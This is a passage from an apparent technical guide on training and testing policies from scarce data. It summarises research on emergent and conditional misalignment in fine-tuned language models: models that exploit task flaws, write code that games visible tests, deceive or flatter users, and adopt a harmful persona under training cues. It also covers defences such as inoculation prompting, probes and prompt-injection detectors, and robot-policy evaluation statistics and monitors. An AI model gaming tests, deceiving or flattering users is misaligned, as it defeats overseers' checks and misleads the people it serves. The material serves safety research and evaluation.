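Conditional misalignment requires the further assumption that a model can have different characters in different contexts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) predicts that a behaviour learned in one context will spread more widely if the model's character there is close to its default one. To test this, the researchers first used 8,000 web texts to train a model to write the same way with a special prompt as it normally would without one. They then trained it to exploit flaws in its tasks under the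 same prompt, and measured how narrowly this behaviour stayed within its context. For a "playful mentor" prompt, the first stage lowered this measure from 18.5 points to −0.1. The measure fell in all nine conditions tested, which is good evidence that distance from the default character matters.

### Adding good examples

Fine-tuning on a small number of good examples can reverse most of the visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues further fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After about 120 examples, only one ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned. Some other kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original level, even after more training.

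Dubiński and colleagues continued training the model on up to 10,000 good chats. Its answers to the plain questions became almost entirely aligned. The additional training also removed most of the conditional effect, but with the code cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. These answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The remaining risk may be larger when a model can act. In Anthropic's experiments with reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that safety training on chats eliminated misalignment in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests of agents.

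A team can also include alignment examples in the original fine-tuning. The difficulty is that a few hundred examples cover few situations, so a model can reproduce them and still be misaligned elsewhere. One alternative is to use their prompts to hold the model close to its original behaviour:

loss = Σ −log π(y|x) + β · Σ KL(π(·|z) ‖ π₀(·|z)).

The first sum is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. In the second, z is a prompt from the alignment set, π₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and the KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers have moved from those of π₀. This penalty preserves the probabilities of all the answers the original model might have given, whereas an ordinary example trains the model towards one recorded answer. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

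Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that such a penalty can let a model learn a narrow bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared several defences and had the most success with mixing in general examples that are likely under an aligned model and unlikely under a misaligned one. No method they compared fully kept the narrow behaviour while preventing broad misalignment. Both approaches also require a trustworthy original model, and mixing in good data hid the misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

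### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad answers in the training set but changes the request so that the user or developer appears to want the bad behaviour. In the earlier email example, the model reply advises a student to "just say you were busy". An inoculated version would add "suggest a convenient lie" to the student's question. After training, users ask questions without this addition.

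Tan and colleagues first tested the idea on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model learned to use capitals but answered later questions in English. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code, the unusual tastes and examples of cheating on tasks. This greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Prompts that did not describe the bad behaviour had little effect.

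They suggest that the instruction works by making the answer less surprising. Under the log loss, each training step pushes up the score of a recorded token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If the model gives a bad token a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If the added instruction raises the probability to 0.80, the push falls to 0.20, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character.

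Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the method can preserve useful skills. They trained Qwen 2 7B on Python solutions that passed the test shown in the prompt but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, two of four wordings produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training. The method also caused no significant loss of performance on clean data, so a team could use it without knowing which examples are bad. However, it weakened instruction following in one of two tests.

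The protection depends on how the instruction is worded. The more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually works, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. But in a task where the model learned to flatter users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Anthropic adds that longer training sometimes weakens the protection.

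Inoculation can also turn the training instruction into a cue for the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler examples with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. When given the training instruction, the inoculated models did so in close to 100% of answers. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases, probably because the wording was so similar. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, except when the models were given instructions very close to that prompt, so the size of the risk depends on the prompt used.

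The original control experiment with insecure code for teaching has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on that code looked aligned on plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect.

Training on a model's own answers reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that requested them. When other questions later came with the same instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning,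 and MacDiarmid and colleagues report that inoculation reduced misalignment there by 75% to 90%. They measured this without the training instruction, so the figure is weak evidence about any remaining conditional effect.

### Stopping early and training fewer layers

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training before misalignment appears. They saved each model several times during training and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that eventually became misaligned, this version had learned at least 90% of the narrow skill. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached 93% after 8 of 40 steps, just before its alignment began to fall. They could not access saved versions of GPT-4o, but reducing its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

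In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about such changes. They compared how often a model shows a trained behaviour inside and outside the training domain. After a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, the two rates fall roughly on a straight line, which is the same for Qwen and Llama models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along this line, so when such a change makes the behaviour spread less, it is mainly because the model has learned the behaviour less well.

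The two findings may be compatible, because a straight line on this scale is a steep curve in ordinary percentages. On an invented line where the position outside the domain is 1.5 times the position inside, minus 3, a rate of 50% inside the domain goes with 0.1% outside, 90% with 14%, and 97.5% with 48%. Most of the spread outside the domain comes with the last few points of learning, so stopping slightly early could prevent much of it while losing little of the learning inside the domain.

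Early stopping may also leave some misalignment hidden. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, under adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, but the early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a model trained on secure code. Training only the later layers of the network is more promising. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it changes the slope of the line, so models still learned the unsafe behaviour well within its domain but showed less of it elsewhere.

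## Testing the trained policy

Test data are often as scarce as training data, because someone has to reset the scene and watch the result of every real rollout. It makes sense to run the tests in an order that can expose cheap-to-find problems early:

1. Run the policy in conditions that match the demonstrations.
2. Change one condition at a time, such as the position of the bin.
3. Use prompts or scenes that resemble training examples the team has doubts about.
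4. Train again with a different random seed and repeat the tests.

| Test | Failures it can show | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | Inability to do the task, compounding error | A wrong goal that fits the demonstrations |
| One change at a time | A wrong goal, reliance on a misleading cue | Problems that need two changes at once, or a change nobody thought of |
| Suspect cues | Conditional misalignment, copied errors | Cues the team does not suspect |
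| New seeds | A result that depended on luck in training | Errors that every run learns from the data |

A low loss on held-out demonstrations cannot replace these tests, because it is a poor guide to success in rollouts.

### What to record in each rollout

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested four kinds of policy in 1,340 rollouts on a low-cost robot arm. The arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red balls. Besides success or failure, Cowling recorded whether the arm started moving, reached the ball, carried it and delivered it.

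These stages helped identify the remedy. ACT, a transformer trained from scratch, always started, but with 12 demonstrations it closed its gripper in the wrong place in 47 of 60 rollouts. More data fixed this, raising ACT's success on the ten ball placements that all the policies shared from 1 in 40 with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100.

Diffusion Policy failed to start moving in 106 of 110 rollouts, regardless of how much data it was trained on. The recordings began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved, and the policy had apparently learned to stay still. After Cowling cut the pauses and retrained the policy, it failed to start in 15 of 150 rollouts.

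Scoring needs checking too. The operator who scored these rollouts knew which policy was running. Cowling later compared the scores with the arm and camera recordings and found 27 errors. Correcting them lowered the number of successes from 473 to 463.

### How much a small test can show

If a policy succeeds in 15 of 20 rollouts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 51% to 91%. There would be a 2.5% chance of 15 or more successes if the true rate were 51%, and the same chance of 15 or fewer if it were 91%.

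| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 75 of 100 | 65% to 83% |

Tests can miss rare failures just as demonstrations can miss rare situations. By the same calculation as before, if a policy completes n rollouts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3/n. For 100 rollouts, that is about 3%, which would mean 30 dropped cans a day for a robot that moves 1,000.

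These figures assume independent rollouts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, does not reset the scene between jobs, so one misplaced part can affect several later jobs. Counting each job as a separate trial would make the interval too narrow, as would counting ten answers to a single prompt as ten trials.

Published tests often use too few rollouts to support the comparisons drawn from them. *PhAIL* (2026) reviewed 13 papers on pretrained robot policies and found that they typically used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. In 12 pairs of tests, Cowling ran the same trained policy twice on the same ten ball placements. The number of successes within each pair differed by 2 on average. Cowling calculated that two policies tested ten times each must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely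 explanation.

### Comparing two policies

The number of rollouts needed to tell a 60% success rate from a 75% one is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 · 0.40 + 0.75 · 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

for each policy, or 300 in total. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Smaller differences are much more expensive: Gao and colleagues put the number for 60% and 70% at about 356 per policy. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 rollouts per task for fine comparisons. That narrows the interval for one policy to about 10 points either way, but it is too few to separate 60% from 70% reliably on a single task.

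Comparing the two intervals by eye can also mislead, as *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns. The intervals for 60 and 75 successes in 100 trials each overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02.

Running both policies on the same scenes reduces the number of rollouts needed, because hard scenes then affect both equally. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), 57 matched pairs can be enough to detect a 20-point difference. That figure applies when the policies get different results in about 30% of scenes. If they disagree more often, the test needs more pairs.

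Stopping early can save rollouts as well, but only under a rule fixed in advance. If a team keeps adding rollouts until an ordinary test becomes significant, it gives chance many opportunities to produce a false result. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduced a test that controls this risk while allowing a decision after any rollout. A later method, N-SCORE, also gives partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as follows:

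1. Start with an evidence score X of 1.
2. Run each policy once and rate its progress on the task from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply X by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ is the new policy's rating and r₀ the old one's. The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier rollouts.
4. Declare the new policy better if X reaches 20. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a planned maximum.

If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose ξ is 0.5, and the new policy is always rated 0.9 and the other policy 0.5. Each round then multiplies X by 1.2, and X passes 20 after 17 rounds. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests of a fixed size. Partial credit has to reflect what matters, so an arm that lifts the can perfectly and then throws it should not get 0.9.

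### Changed conditions and suspect cues

MAGICAL showed that a policy can do fairly well in the demonstrated arrangement and fail when the objects are in different positions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists other changes that disrupt current robot policies, including changes to an object's shape and appearance, the lighting, the background and the wording of the instruction. The most useful changes to test are in factors that stayed constant throughout the demonstrations.

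Changing one condition at a time helps find the cause of a failure. Cowling's tests used dimmer light than the recordings, which might have explained why some arms never moved. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on the uncut recordings started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts, up from 2. SmolVLA, a pretrained model, started in 36, up from 32. Lighting was part of the problem for Diffusion Policy but probably not the main cause for SmolVLA. With only ten rollouts per condition, a team can detect a drop from nine successes to three, but not a moderate decline.

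The experiments on conditional misalignment showed that a language model can answer plain questions well but answer badly when the prompt contains a cue from the training data. The team should list the incidental features of each doubtful group of examples, such as the topic, the answer format and the system prompt, and add them to unrelated questions. If a cue produces bad answers 10% of the time, 29 independent answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is 0.4%, the same chance requires about 750 answers. Sampling that many takes little compute, but they should come from many different questions.

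### Variation between training runs

Testing one trained policy more often does not show what another training run on the same data would produce. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On familiar kinds of sentence, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. When more than one rule fits the data, small random differences can determine which one the model learns.

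Suppose a team trains k policies, runs each m times and averages the results. If p is the average success rate and σ is the standard deviation of the true rates between runs, the variance of the team's estimate is

σ²/k + (p(1 − p) − σ²) / (k · m).

More rollouts per policy shrink only the second term. With p = 70% and σ = 10 points, the standard error is:

| Training runs | Rollouts per run | Standard error |
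|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.0 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 20 | 6.3 points |

Spreading 100 rollouts across policies from five training runs is a better way to judge a dataset or training method than running them all on one policy. Before using a particular policy, the team should test that policy itself, because they need to know its own success rate.

Choosing the best of several runs biases its score upward. If five policies all have a true success rate of 70% and each gets 20 rollouts, the best will score about 16 of 20 on average, so the winner needs a new test. Even a real advantage may not carry over to other data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured image classifiers' resistance to small changes on two test sets. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits but as low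 as 31.1% for pictures of frost on Mars.

Misalignment can also vary between runs, as it did in three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, so one run without misalignment is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. After fine-tuning, only 15 generalised well, although the others often matched them on familiar data. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 different data orders each, only the borderline models varied much. If every fine-tuning run generalises badly, trying another pretrained model may help more than another fine-tuning seed.

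### Why one misalignment score is not enough

EMERGE, a benchmark released in November 2026 with *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It contains 3,202 test items and excludes those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, it measures the change

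Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If deceptive answers rise from 60% to 77%, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

They then compared these profiles with the models' answers to the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers correlated well with the average change (0.84) but did not reliably predict which behaviours had changed. Models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions, yet their average Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Training on one set of bad mathematics answers also gave a rate of zero, but Δ for deception was 0.31. Among 1,317 pairs of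 fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to this loss of ability. Qwen's result may reflect its unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched. Each combination had only one training run, and language models graded the answers. Because the benchmark leaves out the training subject, a team still has to test suspect cues separately.

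### Looking for traces inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it reads. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used them to work out what a model had learned without seeing its training data:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts.
2. For each of the first five tokens, average the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer.
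3. Translate this difference into the words it makes more likely.
4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, step 3 produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". When asked in step 4 for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about doubling returns.

The researchers gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it ask each model five questions. The agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences did so for 39%. The method also detected a preference for cats that a model had acquired through subliminal learning.

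A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably, and broad chat training left little or no trace. Conditional misalignment is a particular concern in mixed datasets, where this method is weakest. The rise in the persona feature before any misaligned answers appeared is another possible warning sign, but detecting it also requires access to the model's activations.

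### Probes trained on a few bad examples

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A team that has found three misaligned answers could train one to detect more. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with 1 to 10 bad examples on two tasks, detecting spam and detecting dishonest answers. Their paper, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, was published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

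Training on all the good examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) generally worked better than using equal numbers of good and bad ones. For the five best probes, it raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also raised the share of bad examples caught by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. Adding spam examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

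Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms when bad answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are bad and the probe catches half of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 50 bad answers and 999 good ones, so a person has to read about 21 flagged answers to find each bad one. An unfamiliar kind of misalignment is also much harder to recognise than spam.

Probes can learn shortcuts, as policies do. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. A standard probe flagged 80% of harmless copies with the attack removed, because it had learned position and formatting rather than the attack itself. The researchers' own classifier flagged 59% of such copies after standard training and 17% after training that included matched harmless examples. However, in new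 applications, the share of plain-text attacks it caught fell from 89% to 58%. A team with few bad examples should therefore write a matched harmless version of each one, then test the probe on material from other sources.

### Monitoring a robot in use

No set of tests covers every situation, so a robot may also need a monitor that can stop it. Agia's system, Sentinel, uses separate detectors for erratic behaviour and for lack of progress.

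The detector for erratic behaviour works with policies that use action chunking but predict a new chunk before finishing the last one. The two predictions overlap in time, and a policy in familiar conditions should roughly agree with itself. Because it may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, the detector compares many sampled predictions instead of one from each moment. It adds up the differences over the rollout:

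η = Σ D(previous prediction, new prediction),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of samples are. An alarm sounds when η exceeds a threshold that about 95% of successful rollouts stay below. Setting the threshold requires no examples of failure.

The consistency detector will not flag a robot that acts consistently but puts the can in the wrong place. To catch such failures, a vision-language model receives the task description and a video of the rollout so far, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency detector alone caught 44% of failures, and the two together caught 93%.

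On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, the combined system caught all 10 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 10 successful rollouts. With only 10 failures tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 69%. Agia set the threshold from 10 successful rollouts. Even if the threshold equals the highest score from those rollouts, the next successful rollout has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. Keeping that risk to 5% takes at least 19 rollouts. This calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, which is why *SAFECAST* (2026) trains failure detectors on deliberately altered scenes. Sentinel detects failures only as they happen, so its warning may come too late to catch a falling glass.

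### Deciding what to do with the policy

Before testing, the team should write down the success rate it needs, the conditions of use and any outcomes it will not tolerate. If it needs 95% success, 59 rollouts without a failure are enough to rule out a lower rate with 95% confidence. If one rollout fails, the team needs 93 rollouts in total.

| Test results | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above the required rate in every condition of use, and suspect cues produce no intolerable behaviour | Accept |
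| The policy fails in situations the demonstrations barely cover, or success is still rising with more data | Collect more, mainly in those situations |
| The policy repeats a flaw found in the recordings, or misbehaves under a cue from them | Clean the data again and retrain |
| The policy is reliable in some conditions, but the team cannot fix or test the others | Restrict use to the tested conditions, with a monitor and a person who can intervene |

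If the interval for the success rate includes the required rate, the team should run more rollouts before choosing. For example, 15 successes in 20 rollouts are not enough to show whether the policy meets a 70% requirement. When the demonstrations are both flawed and too few, the team should clean them and change how it records before collecting more, since new demonstrations would otherwise repeat the flaw. After retraining, the team has to repeat the tests the old policy passed, using scenes and prompts that were not used to choose the fix.

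Some safety requirements are too strict to confirm with rollouts. Showing that a serious accident happens less than once in 10,000 rollouts would take about 30,000 rollouts without a serious accident. A team that cannot run that many should limit what the robot can physically do, for example by capping its speed and force near people.
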